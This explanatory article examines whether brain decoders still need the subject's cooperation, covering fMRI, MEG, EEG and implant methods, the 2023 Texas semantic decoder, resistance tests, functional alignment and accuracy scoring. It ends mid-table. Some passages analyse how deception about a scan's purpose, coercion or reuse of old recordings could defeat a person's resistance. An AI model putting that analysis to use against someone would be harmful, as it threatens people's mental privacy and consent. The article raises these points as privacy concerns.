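# Does decoding the brain still need the subject's cooperation?

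## How brain decoders work and what cooperation they need

A neural decoder is a program that estimates what a person perceives, imagines or intends from a recording of brain activity. In 2008, an early decoder built by the neuroscientist Jack Gallant and his team at the University of California, Berkeley, predicted from brain scans which image, out of a large set, a volunteer had seen. Three years later, Shinji Nishimoto, of the same laboratory, led a reconstruction of film clips from scans, according to Scientific American's *Advances in Mind-Decoding Technologies Raise Hopes (and Worries)*. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a semantic decoder, which recovers the meaning of language rather than its exact words. They reported that it worked only for people who had spent hours in a scanner training it and who did not resist.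 How much these limits protect people depends on what counts as cooperation, which depends on how decoders record brain activity, learn from it and transfer from one brain to another.

### What the recordings measure

Neurons signal electrically, within milliseconds, and their activity also changes the local blood supply over several seconds. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain called voxels. A scan divides the brain into hundreds of thousands to millions of them, according to *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025). fMRI gives good spatial detail but poor timing. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) notes that every image mixes the effects of all the words a person heard over several seconds. Still, fMRI decoders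 can produce output quickly. *Reading Minds (Almost)*, by d'Oleire Uquillas, describes a Princeton study that took only seconds to produce a rough image of what a person in the scanner was looking at.

An fMRI scanner is huge, expensive and fixed in place, and the person inside has to keep their head still because a shift of a few millimetres moves each voxel onto different tissue. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures similar blood changes by shining light through the skull from a wearable cap, but its images are coarser. Huth told Scientific American that when he and Tang blurred their fMRI data to imitate a research-grade fNIRS headset, the decoded text "doesn't get that much worse".

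Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of neural currents with sensors around the head. The fields are so faint that conventional machines need magnetically shielded rooms, and the head must stay still relative to the sensors. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. It needs only a cap or headset, but the skull blurs the signal, and electrical activity from the muscles and eyes interferes with it. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), 35 volunteers typed sentences they had briefly memorised, and a program called Brain2Qwerty estimated the text from their brain activity. It got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. d’Ascoli and colleagues also decoded MEG better than EEG, using recordings of 723 people reading or listening, but the MEG and EEG participants had not read or heard the same sentences.

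Electrodes inside the skull give the cleanest signal, but from a small area. Surgeons lay grids on the brain's surface (electrocorticography, or ECoG) or push fine arrays into the tissue to detect the firing of nearby neurons. Because this takes neurosurgery, the volunteers are patients. The 43-year-old woman in *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* had a 256-channel grid because her doctors were looking for the source of her seizures. With a vocabulary of 50 words, d'Ascoli and colleagues ranked the right word first 20% of the time using recordings from outside the skull; they cite 39.5% for an electrode implanted in the motor cortex.

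*Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, compiles typical settings from individual studies. Other equipment differs, and the spacing of sensors is a separate measure from how precisely they locate activity.

| Method | Speed | Spatial detail | Practical demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | One image every 2 seconds, of a slower blood response | Voxels 2.6 mm across, over much of the brain | Lying still in a scanner |
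| Optical (fNIRS and related) | About 1 reading per second after filtering | Light sources and detectors 13 mm apart, surface only | A cap or headset |
| MEG | 1,000 samples per second | 208 sensors around the head | A shielded room and a still head |
| EEG | 1,024 samples per second | 128 electrodes on the scalp | A cap or headset |
| Surface grid (ECoG) | Fast; depends on the analysis | Contacts 1.33 mm apart, under the grid only | Surgery |
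| Array in the tissue | 30,000 samples per second | 256 electrodes in one small region | Surgery |

### How a decoder learns

Decoders learn from labelled data: brain recordings paired with a record of what the person was seeing, hearing or saying at the time. One way to use the pairs is to train a network to go straight from recording to content. d’Ascoli and colleagues cut their MEG and EEG recordings into three-second windows, each starting when a word began, and trained a network *f* to turn each window *x* into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a word's meaning inside a language model. The decoded word is then the one in a fixed vocabulary *V* whose own embedding *e(w)* points in the most similar direction:

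decoded word = the *w* in *V* that maximises cos( *f(x)*, *e(w)* )

The method requires someone to know exactly when each word occurred.

The other way runs through an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a stimulus. The 2023 Texas decoder worked like this. As Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* explains, it generated many candidate word sequences, predicted how the user's brain would respond to each, and compared the predictions with the actual scan. In terms of probability,

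P(words | recording) ∝ P(recording | words) × P(words)

where the encoding model supplies the first factor on the right and a language model supplies the second. The second factor is a generative prior: it comes from the text generator's training and contains nothing from the person's brain, so fluent output alone is weak evidence of good decoding.

The cooperation a decoder needs depends heavily on where its training labels come from. When a person listens to a recorded story, the experimenter already has the transcript, so the person only has to hear the story. Speech aloud can be labelled from the audio; the Chinese-speaking patient read each character out three times to train her decoder. Inner speech, the words a person says silently to themselves, leaves no outward trace. Researchers can label it with the words they prompted on a screen, but Yang and colleagues warn that a prompt does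 not prove that the person complied on every trial.

The amount of training data a decoder needs depends on the recording method, and cleaner signals require less. For the Texas decoder, three people listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, according to an expert comment published by the Science Media Centre (2023). In one 2023 implant study covered in Yang and colleagues' survey, collecting training data took 41 minutes a day on average, and the whole preparation, including breaks and model training, took 140 minutes. For a later implant user, the decoder got 0.44% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary after half an hour of training data, and 9.8% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary after another 1.4 hours.

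### Why one person's decoder fails on another

Brains differ in size and folding, but this is a fairly small problem because software can stretch one brain scan to fit another fairly well. Differences in fine layout are a larger problem. When two people watch the same scene, their visual cortices carry much the same information, but it is spread over different patterns of voxels.

*Hyperalignment* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2020) reviews a test of how well brain activity can be matched across people. Volunteers watched the same film, and a classifier had to recognise a short segment from one person's brain activity using only the other viewers' responses as a guide. With the brains matched by anatomy, the classifier was right 1.0% of the time, against a chance level below 0.1%. With functional alignment, which matches brains by how they respond rather than by where regions lie, accuracy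 rose to between 10.4% and 13.7%, depending on the variant. Anatomy alone therefore allows some decoding across people, with accuracy at least ten times chance here, but most of what their brains share becomes usable only after someone has measured how the new person's brain responds. With implants, two patients' electrodes also record from different groups of neurons, and no alignment can recover activity that was never recorded.

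Noise also differs between people. Among people who read the same French book in the same type of machine, d'Ascoli and colleagues found accuracies from 19% to 38% on their main measure. Much of the failure comes from weak signals. When the researchers averaged eight predictions for the same word, accuracy rose to nearly 80% in the dataset with the most recording per person, which covers only three people.

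When the signal is weak, a decoder may barely work on a person it wasn't trained on. Yang and colleagues compared five methods for using EEG to tell which of five phrases a person was imagining, a task where guessing scores 20%. The methods scored 25.7% to 30.2% when trained and tested on the same people, but 18.9% to 20.2% when tested on a person absent from training.

### How much a decoder needs from a new person

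Decoders fall into three groups by how much they rely on the person they decode. In full training, researchers build the decoder from that person's own labelled data. For fMRI, this can take tens of hours of scanning, which *StableMind* (2026) describes as often expensive and impractical.

Short calibration takes a decoder already trained on other people's recordings and fits it to a new person with a small amount of new data. Most of the network built by d'Ascoli and colleagues is shared by everyone in a dataset, but one layer is specific to each person and must be fitted before the network can work on someone new. *StableMind* addresses a more restricted version of the task, in which only the trained decoder is still available, not the original volunteers' scans. Calibration can also be unlabelled, using the new person's recordings without any record of which stimulus produced which response.

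Zero-shot decoding uses no data from the new person for training or calibration. d'Ascoli and colleagues use the term differently, for decoding words that were absent from training, in people whose data the network had already trained on. *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) presents a "training-free" fMRI decoder that handles new people and new scanners without fine-tuning, but it infers the new brain's layout from example stimuli and responses given as context. The new person still has to supply labelled data, so in terms of the cooperation required, this is short calibration.

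### The five parts of cooperation

A decoder needs the person to cooperate by accepting recording, keeping still, supplying labelled data, attending to the task, and not resisting. Shorter calibration reduces only the amount of labelled data the person must supply, and zero-shot decoding removes only that requirement. Anyone who wanted to decode an unwilling person would have to meet the other requirements through pressure, deception, or the reuse of existing recordings.

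People already face pressure to accept brain recording. In 2019 a school in Jinhua, China, tried out EEG headbands that monitored pupils' concentration, and sent reports to their parents. A year earlier the South China Morning Post had reported that dozens of Chinese factories and businesses were monitoring workers' emotions with brain sensors. A scientist told the paper that the devices had "caused some discomfort and resistance in the beginning" and that the workers then got used to them. Scientific American describes both cases. Nobody can put a person in an MRI scanner without their noticing, but it is easy to deceive them about the purpose, because a scan for a medical complaint and a scan for decoding can seem the same to the person being scanned. Recording from an implant is the hardest to impose, although patients who have one for treatment already produce the signal.

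Reusing existing recordings avoids the problem of acceptance. Seven of the nine datasets that d’Ascoli and colleagues used came from public archives, and other laboratories had made several of them for quite different purposes. One came from an EEG study of 334 people at nine laboratories, which tested whether the brain anticipates the sound of a predictable word. Years later, d’Ascoli and colleagues used recordings from 295 of those people to train a word decoder. The original participants had consented and ethics boards had approved the work, but the same technical step would work on recordings obtained less ethically.

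Guards can order a prisoner to lie still and restrain their head, but the prisoner can still damage a scan with small movements of the jaw or neck. Deceiving a person into thinking the scan is medical works better than force, because patients keep still when they want a scan to succeed. Stillness also matters less with lighter equipment, since headsets and implants move with the head. d’Ascoli and colleagues decoded words above chance from every participant without removing movement artifacts or faulty channels from their MEG and EEG data, though the participants were volunteers who sat quietly and weren't trying to spoil the recording.

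How easily someone could extract labelled data from a person depends on the content being decoded. For heard or seen material, it is easy. Playing a story or showing a film during a brain recording provides the labels, whether or not the person knows their purpose. A headset worn while watching videos on a phone could collect the same kind of data. For inner speech, the labels are accurate only if the person actually thinks the prompted words, and pressure is a poor way to ensure this because nobody can check whether they did.

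Attention is harder still to force. Yang and colleagues note that when two people talk at once, the listener's attention changes how the auditory regions represent the speech, so the recording differs if the listener is thinking about something else. An interrogator can demand attention and check for it with questions afterwards, but an absorbing film may work better than a threat. Haxby and colleagues point out that film-makers design films to hold and guide attention. In a matched comparison, classifiers recognised responses to film in one part of the visual cortex twice as accurately as responses to still pictures.

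A person can still resist decoding through countermeasures, which are mental or physical acts meant to spoil it, such as silently counting or moving the head. Threats can deter physical countermeasures but are less effective against mental ones, which an observer cannot see and may not be able to distinguish from ordinary distraction. Deception prevents both kinds, because a person who does not know that decoding is going on has no reason to resist it. Nor can a person use countermeasures against a recording that has already been made.

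An old recording can therefore satisfy all five requirements if the person held still and paid attention at the time, and if either the labels survive or the decoder needs none. It holds only what was in the person's mind during that session, so nobody can use it to ask them anything new. But it could still serve as calibration data for a later recording of the same person, in which case their earlier cooperation would be used against them.

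### Cooperation is not consent

Consent is informed and free agreement, which is different from cooperation. A pupil who wears a headband because the school requires it cooperates fully but hasn't meaningfully consented. A volunteer who signs every form and then falls asleep in the scanner has consented but isn't cooperating. Only cooperation affects the data a decoder receives, so a decoder's need for a cooperative subject doesn't ensure that anyone asked for the subject's permission.

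The gap widens over time, because people agree to a recording based on what they think it can reveal. Tang has written that what researchers could decode from a scan a year from now may be very different from what they can decode today. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, who campaigns for legal "neurorights", told Scientific American that the Neurorights Foundation had surveyed the user agreements of 30 neurotechnology companies. All 30 companies claimed ownership of users' brain data, and most claimed the right to sell it.

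### Reading the scores

An accuracy score is hard to interpret without its chance level, the score that guessing would get. In two-way identification, the decoder chooses between the true stimulus and a wrong one, so chance is 50%. Top-1 retrieval is the share of trials in which the decoder ranks the true stimulus first among a fixed set of *N* candidates, so chance is 1/*N* if all are equally likely. Top-10 retrieval is the share in which the true stimulus ranks among the first ten.

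The number of candidates can make one decoder look excellent or poor. Suppose a decoder gives every candidate a match score. The scores of wrong candidates scatter in a bell curve, and the true candidate's score scatters just as widely around an average 1.8 standard deviations higher. The decoder never changes, but its top-1 accuracy does:

| Candidates | Chance | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% |
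| 10 | 10% | 61% |
| 100 | 1% | 26% |

The same decoder could thus get a headline of "90% accurate" or "26% accurate". D'Ascoli and colleagues reached 20% accuracy among 50 words, where chance is 2%, and a top-10 accuracy of up to 37% among 250 words, where chance is 4%. Neither result is close to reading a sentence reliably. Fixed candidates also make the task easier than it would be outside a laboratory, where nobody gives the decoder a list that includes the right answer.

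A decoder can score above nominal chance without using brain activity. In one diagnostic test that Yang and colleagues describe, the input format revealed the length of each sentence, and pure noise was enough to retrieve the right item 66.3% of the time, compared with 90.6% for real MEG. In an older EEG study, a decoder recognised 45.5% of imagined words from a set of five when each word had its own block of trials, but accuracy fell to chance when the words came in random or sequential order. Researchers can check for this problem by running the decoder on signals that contain no brain activity. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) did this for Brain2Qwerty, the typing decoder, and found that accuracy per character, weighted so that common letters did not dominate, fell from 34.9% with real MEG to 6.8% with synthetic signals. Such shortcuts therefore do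 not explain the typing result, though its realistic baseline is about twice the nominal chance of 3.45%.

Researchers often score running text by word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words in the original. d'Ascoli and colleagues' decoder turned "Sherlock Holmes sat up with a whistle" into "Sherlock Holmes stretched up on the wall", which is four substitutions in seven words, or 57%. Replacing "sat" with "stretched" counts as one error, the same as replacing it with an unrelated word like "banana".

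Semantic similarity scores are meant to correct this by comparing embeddings of the decoded and original text. They suit semantic decoders, which aren't designed to recover exact words, but a paraphrase can score well even if it loses a name or a "not". The choice of measure also affects how large an advance looks. *Subject-Invariant Cross-Modal Decoding of Perceived Speech from Brain Recordings* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports that its method for decoding heard speech across people improved top-1 accuracy by more than 10.6% over baseline methods. Rank accuracy, which reflects how high the true candidate stands in the whole list, improved by only a little more than 1.7%.

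## The experiments that tested cooperation with a language decoder

The belief that nobody can decode language from an unwilling person's brain rests largely on two tests in one study. Jerry Tang, Amanda LeBel, Shailee Jain and Alexander Huth published it in *Nature Neuroscience* on 1 May 2023, seven months after the preprint that van Deelen covered in *Researchers Report Decoding Thoughts from fMRI Data*. In the first test, the researchers applied decoders trained on some people's scans to other people. In the second, people whose own decoders worked well tried to spoil the output. Both tests disrupt the decoder's comparison between a predicted brain response and a real one.

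### Training on 16 hours of stories

Three people lay in an fMRI scanner for 16 hours over 15 sessions and listened to stories from *The Moth Radio Hour* and *Modern Love*. A photo caption in NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) says this training data came from members of the laboratory.

The participants had little to do. *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?* (Antonello, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same laboratory, reports that subjects in recordings of this kind listened attentively and gave no responses. The team wanted stories that were fun to hear, because bored listeners were less likely to produce good data, according to MIT Technology Review's *Brain scans can translate a person’s thoughts into words* (2023).

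At one image every two seconds, 16 hours of scanning gives 28,800 images, and the transcripts supply the labels. The researchers used them to fit a separate encoding model for each person. First they ran the transcripts through GPT-1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2018, and took the numbers from its ninth layer as a description of each word in context. Then they used linear regression to find, for every voxel *v*, the weights *w* that best turned those numbers into the measured response:

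predicted response of voxel *v* at time *t* = Σ *w*(*v*, *d*) · *x*(*t* − *d*), summed over several delays *d*

Here *x*(*t* − *d*) describes the words the person heard *d* seconds earlier. The delays account for the blood signal, which rises and falls over about ten seconds after a burst of neural activity (Freeman, 2023, *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans*). Each word therefore affects about five images, and each image can reflect more than 20 words. Huth told Freeman that this is why the decoder recovers the overall idea and not the exact wording.

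Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Thought*, rebuilt the method outside the Texas laboratory. They report that the regression penalises large weights to keep predictions stable, and that the decoder uses only the 10,000 voxels that the model predicts best, out of roughly 100,000.

### From a scan to a string of words

To decode a new scan with brain responses *R*, the program looks for the word sequence *S* that maximises P(*R* | *S*) × P(*S*), with the first factor from the encoding model and the second from a language model. Antonello and colleagues give the formula for the first factor in full. It treats the scan as the predicted response *R̂*(*S*) plus bell-curve noise:

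log P(*R* | *S*) = −½ (*R* − *R̂*(*S*))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*R* − *R̂*(*S*)) + constant

The probability falls as the real scan gets further from the prediction. The matrix Σ describes how prediction errors in different voxels vary together, which keeps the decoder from counting one shared error thousands of times. The researchers estimated Σ from the model's errors on stories held out of training.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. Suppose the decoder has reached "i walked to the" and is considering three next words. The brain has only two voxels, with independent errors of variance 1, and the scan shows responses of 2 and −1. Each word's fit is then exp(−*D*/2), where *D* is the squared distance between the responses predicted for that word and the actual responses.

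| Next word | Language model's probability | Predicted responses | *D* | Fit | Share after multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.6 | 0, 0 | 5.0 | 0.08 | 31% |
| bank | 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 20% |
| window | 0.1 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 49% |

The language model favours "car", but the scan fits "window" so much better that "window" wins.

No computer could score every possible story this way, so the decoder uses a beam search, which builds the text one word at a time. GPT-1 proposes likely next words for each candidate sequence, the encoding model scores each extended sequence against the scan, and the decoder keeps only the best. According to *BrainLLM* (2023), a paper on a rival method, the 2023 decoder kept up to 200 sequences at once and at most five continuations of each. GPT-1's probabilities mainly determine which words are proposed, so a word it considers very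 unlikely is never scored, however well it would have matched the scan. *BrainLLM* adds that the search often discards the words the person actually heard.

MIT Technology Review reported that the team had trained GPT-1 on sentences from Reddit, 240 stories from *The Moth* and transcripts of *Modern Love*. Its proposals therefore suited the kind of first-person story that the participants were listening to.

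The search returns a string of words for any scan, including a scan of someone else's brain or of a person thinking about giraffes. So when decoding fails, it produces wrong text, and someone who doesn't know what the person heard may have trouble recognising the error.

### How well it worked on willing participants

The baseline for the tests of cooperation is how well the decoder worked with cooperative participants. When one heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The researchers hand-picked this and other published examples to illustrate typical behaviour. Over whole stories, the decoder did better than chance at 72% to 82% of time points, according to Scientific American, and its text closely matched the intended meaning about half the time, according to UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories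 in People’s Minds* (2023). Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people’s thoughts using brain scans* gives a word error rate of 92% to 94%. The decoder also regularly mixed up pronouns. Huth said "It doesn't know who is doing what to whom", which is a serious defect if the output is to be used as evidence.

Antonello and colleagues later scored this type of decoder on three people, each with 20 hours of training stories. They measured how similar the decoded text was in meaning to the original in 20-second windows. To set a chance level, they had the language model write text without brain data. The decoder beat chance by 14.6, 14.6 and 18.7 standard deviations. Luck cannot explain these scores, but they do not mean that the decoded text was close to the original.

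Suvakovic and colleagues built a second decoder that feeds scans directly into a newer language model, Llama 3.2. It picked the correct next word out of 100 candidates 43% of the time, but it scored about the same when the researchers replaced all the brain data with zeros. The Texas laboratory's scores avoid this problem because they are measured against a chance level that includes what the language model can predict without brain data.

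Suvakovic and colleagues independently rebuilt the Texas method, and their version also worked, but less well. By a standard measure called BLEU-1, about 18% of the words decoded from one participant appeared in the original text, compared with 23% to 25% in the 2023 results. They used different test stories and split the data differently, which may account for part of the gap.

Although the decoder was trained only on spoken stories, it could also identify which of five short stories a participant was silently telling and describe some events in silent films. Rainer Goebel, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, told the Science Media Centre that this part of the study was exploratory, with little data and many more errors.

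The decoder also did not depend on a single brain region. The researchers tested three regions involved in language separately, and NIH reports that, by most measures, any one of them was enough to perform well above chance. Two of them could each reproduce most of the word sequences decoded from the whole brain. A person would therefore be unlikely to block the decoder by suppressing activity in one region.

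### Decoders trained on other people

The researchers first tested whether a decoder could work on someone who hadn't spent 16 hours being recorded to train it. They applied decoders trained on other participants' recordings to a person who was listening to a story. These decoders "performed barely above chance", according to the paper, as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Researchers Use A.I. to Decode Words From Brain Scans*. The university described the results as unintelligible in its release.

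A decoder trained on one person predicts responses in that person's voxels, so using it on another person requires a map between the two brains. According to Suvakovic and colleagues, the Texas method added functional alignment only in later work. Without it, the map has to come from anatomy, and in the experiment that Haxby and colleagues reviewed, anatomical alignment identified less than a tenth as many film segments as functional alignment did. A near-failure was therefore likely in 2023, even if the participants' brains represented the stories in much the same way.

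With an encoding model from another brain, the decoder in the example above would still get three predictions and choose a word. But those predictions would describe a different pattern of voxels, so its choice would be close to random.

The cross-person test shows that this decoder needed either data from the person it was decoding or a better way than anatomy to match one person's brain to another's. NIH goes further, saying that training on a person's own data "would need the person's active cooperation". That claim is an inference from what it takes to collect 16 hours of good fMRI data, and the test did not examine it. The participants lay still and followed a story, which a person deceived about the purpose of the scan might also do.

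Francisco Pereira, a scientist at the US National Institute of Mental Health who has worked on decoders for decades, defended the inference on practical grounds. He told STAT News that anyone who can force a person into a scanner for 16 hours and get them to think about things already has that person in "a pretty compromised situation". This is a good argument about the 2023 decoder, but it weakens as training time falls, and 16 hours was never a hard minimum. In *Decoding Continuous Character-based Language from Non-invasive Brain Recordings* (2024), another group trained a decoder for each of 20 people on 151 minutes of spoken narratives and reported that it could reconstruct continuous language.

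Experts disagreed at the time about whether decoders would come to need less training on each person. Martin Schrimpf, a computational neuroscientist at EPFL in Lausanne, guessed that they would need less customisation as researchers found what brains have in common. Huth expected the opposite, because more accurate models would capture more individual detail. Within a year, Huth's own laboratory had evidence for Schrimpf's view. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) used functional alignment to transfer decoders between people. With the same amount of data from the new person, the transferred decoders did better than decoders trained on that person alone.

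### Two stories at once

In another experiment in the 2023 study, participants listened to one of two stories played at the same time and ignored the other. The decoder recovered the meaning of the story they listened to, according to Scimex's *Mind-reading device can tell the story you're imagining*, which carries the journal publisher's release.

Participants heard both stories, so sound alone does not determine what the decoder produces. This supports the idea that people have some control, because they can at least partly remove a voice from the decoded text by turning their attention away from it.

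But the decoder missed the ignored story because the listener was following another one, which it did pick up. An observer who played two recordings to a person could therefore learn which one held the person's interest, and that may be more revealing than the words of either. The participants were also following an instruction, and the experiment did not test whether a person can ignore a voice that says something frightening or personally important.

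### Trained participants who resisted

The second cooperation test used people who had already provided the data needed for a working decoder. While a story played in the scanner, the participants silently counted, or named and imagined animals, or told themselves a different story. The researchers checked whether the decoder could still recover the story that was playing.

The decoder largely could not work without the subject's cooperation. Huth said that it "just kind of fell apart entirely", and in Cottier's *Can AI Read Your Mind?* he describes the output as "gobbledygook". He concluded that the person in the scanner ultimately controls what the decoder produces.

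The evidence is better for naming animals and telling a silent story than for counting or mental arithmetic. BBC Science Focus' *This machine can read your mind* lists counting among the tasks that interfered with the decoder, and Science News and Cottier mention mental arithmetic. But NIH, UT Austin and Freeman name only the animals and the silent story when they report what blocked decoding. A difference in how well the tasks work is plausible, because naming animals and telling a story both fill the mind with word meanings, which the encoding model tracks, while counting involves very few. A person trying to resist a semantic decoder would therefore do better to tell themselves a story than to count.

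The researchers scored the output against the story that was playing, so the test measured whether participants could hide what they heard, but not whether they revealed what they were thinking about instead. Huth's descriptions suggest that the output made little sense at all. Still, the same decoder could recover silently told stories when participants were not also listening to something, so people who resist by silently telling a story may sometimes reveal that story.

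### Why resistance may be harder outside this experiment

The study had three participants. If all three resisted successfully, that is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how many people can. If 63% of people could not resist, three people picked at random would still all succeed about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so by the usual statistical standard the result is compatible with most people failing. The researchers also did not pick these three at random.

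People who work in a brain-decoding laboratory know what the decoder responds to. The subjects had also spent many hours in the scanner, which made them unusually good at lying still and concentrating. They knew when they were being decoded, had a method of resistance ready, and faced no consequences if it failed. A frightened or exhausted person who didn't know how the decoder works might resist less effectively, but might also be too distracted to decode at all. The study doesn't show which effect would be larger.

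The experimenters chose and played the story that subjects tried to protect, which made the decoder easy to score, but an interrogator would want something they didn't already know, such as a memory, an opinion or a plan. Not thinking of a name when someone asks for it is probably harder than ignoring a story, since people find it difficult to suppress a thought on purpose. Researchers have also long studied countermeasures to lie and recognition tests, but those tests use quite different questioning.

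Participants also had to resist only while a story was playing, whereas a person under real pressure might have to resist for hours. An hour contains 180 windows of 20 seconds, so someone who succeeded in 95% of them would leave nine, or three minutes in total, open to decoding. The interrogator would not know which three minutes these were, but could repeat the same recording or question and look for decoded text that recurs.

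Finally, nobody had designed this decoder to beat resistance. Its encoding model and noise estimate both came from people listening attentively to one story. When a participant named animals, the model could only treat the brain's response to them as error. A purpose-built decoder could learn from volunteers who resist on instruction, and model the story and the distraction together. It could also use the sound of speech. Tang and colleagues suggested that future decoders might combine meaning with lower-level features such as phonemes or acoustics, according to The Decoder's *AI system reconstructs words from brain data*. A person who is thinking about animals still hears the voice in the headphones, so a decoder might be able to recover the story from regions that process sound even when it can't from regions that process meaning.

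How well such a decoder would work depends on why the original one failed. The distracted brain may have hardly represented the meaning of the story, in which case no algorithm could recover it. Or the meaning may have been there but mixed with something stronger, in which case a better algorithm might separate them. The selective-listening result fits both explanations. Training new decoders on recordings made during resistance could help to decide between them, but the 2023 study did not do this.

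Better algorithms extracted much more from cooperative listeners. Antonello and colleagues raised the average score from 16.0 to 23.0 standard deviations above chance by averaging over many slightly different decoders and replacing GPT-1 with the larger Llama 2 in the encoding model. For their best participant, the improved encoding model picked out the correct moment of the story from more than 140,000 alternatives over 30% of the time. These gains required nothing more from the participants. Decoding a 15-minute scan took about 500 hours on a high-end graphics processor, which in 2024 ruled out almost any use outside research. Antonello and colleagues restate the 2023 finding that participants can block decoding by thinking of something else, and say researchers should keep re-testing it as algorithms improve.

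### The authors' warning and how the press reported it

Tang and colleagues wrote in their 2023 paper that future decoders might get around the need for the subject's cooperation, as Smithsonian magazine and The Decoder reported. At the press briefing, Tang said that "this could all change as technology gets better" and called for policies to protect mental privacy.

They also warned that people might deliberately misinterpret a decoder's output for malicious purposes, regardless of its accuracy. Cooperation does not protect against this, and resistance could make it worse. The search always produces words, so even if a person spoils the decoding, a hostile interrogator could present the resulting text as a confession.

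Much of the public account was more definite than the paper, which had reported results "barely above chance" with one way of matching different people's brains. The university's own release included a list of questions and answers. The answer was "No" both to whether someone could use the technology on a person without their knowledge, for example to interrogate political prisoners, and to whether the training could be skipped. The release also said that participants could "easily and completely" defeat the decoder, although in answer to the last question Tang urged early regulation.

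Journalists went further. Science News reported that the method worked on three people "but only if they wanted it to". Cottier wrote that the models "can't extract anything useful without cooperation". In The Columbian, a neuroscientist who had not worked on the study judged the threat to privacy minimal. Goebel considered it "virtually impossible" for someone to secretly access a person's mind with this decoder. That was reasonable for a machine that filled a room and needed 16 hours of training. He also said that the potential dangers would come from implants and "certainly not" from fMRI, but a study of three participants can't support that forecast.

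The word "wanted" is the most misleading of these simplifications because it confuses cooperation with consent. The decoder needed only the participants' attention to a story. The bioethicist Marcello Ienca's commentary on speech decoding, *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* (2026), discusses a distinction drawn by Narayan Sankaran and Winston Chiong. Some decoders use signals from the motor areas that control speech, which are closely tied to a deliberate attempt to speak. Semantic decoders use signals that are active whether or not the person means to communicate. The Texas decoder is semantic, so its output depends on what a person is thinking about, and their willingness to share it matters only if it changes what they think.

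In a 2025 release from the same university, *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia*, Airhart repeated that the decoder, since improved, works only with people who participate willingly in training. By then the training took about an hour and consisted of watching short silent videos such as Pixar films.

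## Adapting a decoder to a new person with little data

Functional alignment, which matches brains by their responses, let the Texas laboratory cut a new person's time in the scanner from 16 hours to about one. The new person still has to supply data, but the data no longer has to involve language.

### How functional alignment works

When two people watch the same film in a scanner, the brain images taken 90 seconds into each recording correspond to each other. A computer can therefore look for a rule that turns one person's images into the other's. *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli* (2025) describes two kinds of rule. Hyperalignment maps everyone's activity into one common space, and a neural code converter maps one person's activity directly onto another's.

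Tang and Huth used converters. They call the new person the goal participant and the people with long recordings the reference participants. For every voxel *j* in a reference brain, a converter estimates the activity from many voxels in the goal participant's brain:

predicted activity of reference voxel *j* at time *t* = Σ *W*(*i*, *j*) · *G*(*i*, *t*), summed over the goal participant's voxels *i*

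Here *G*(*i*, *t*) is the activity of the goal participant's voxel *i*, and *W*(*i*, *j*) is that voxel's weight in the sum. The computer fits the weights once, on the shared film. It can then convert any recording of the goal participant into the pattern the reference brain would probably have shown, which the reference participant's decoder can turn into text.

Suppose a reference voxel responds to people. In the goal participant, voxel A responds equally to people and buildings, and voxel B responds only to buildings. Subtracting B from A leaves the response to people, so the converter gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1. Anatomical alignment would instead use the voxel at the matching coordinates. If that is B, the decoder will mistake buildings for people.

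Tang and Huth (2026) note in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* that converters make no assumptions about anatomy. The useful voxels can therefore be anywhere the scan covers.

Fitting the weights is harder than the example suggests, because there are far more weights than brain images. In the 2026 study, the researchers modelled each of the goal participant's voxels using the 10,000 best voxels from each of three reference participants, which gives 30,000 weights per voxel. Twenty-four minutes of scanning gives only 720 images. Countless sets of weights would fit those images perfectly, and most would fail on the next one. Tang and Huth therefore used ridge regression, which looks for the weights that minimise

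Σ (actual activity − predicted activity)² + λ Σ (weight)²

The second term penalises large weights, so the fit cannot depend on a few voxels that happened to match. The researchers chose λ by setting aside blocks of 40 consecutive images and checking which value gave the best predictions for them.

Functional alignment saves data because it starts from other people's brain responses. A model trained only on the new person has to work out how each voxel responds to hundreds of features of word meaning (985 in one version). With a converter, the reference participants have already supplied that information over many hours. In the 2026 study the conversion ran from the reference brains to the new one, and the two steps combined by multiplication:

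encoding model for the new person = (stimulus features → reference voxels) × (reference voxels → new person's voxels)

The first factor takes hours of scanning, but none of it from the new person. Only the second factor requires the new person's data.

### Moving the language decoder to another person

Tang and Huth's transfer study appeared as a conference paper in 2024 and in *Current Biology* in February 2025. In the conference version, three people each took a turn as the goal participant, with the other two as references. The researchers trained each reference decoder on 10 hours of stories. They fitted one set of converters on stories and another on silent films. The goal participant then listened once to a new story. The researchers combined the two reference decoders' predictions to make the result less sensitive to individual quirks.

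They scored the decoded text with BERTScore, a measure of semantic similarity, and compared the scores with those of a decoder trained on 10 hours of the goal participant's own data, which served as a ceiling.

| Data from the person being decoded | Score (standard deviations above chance) | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours of stories, own decoder | 15.3 | 100% |
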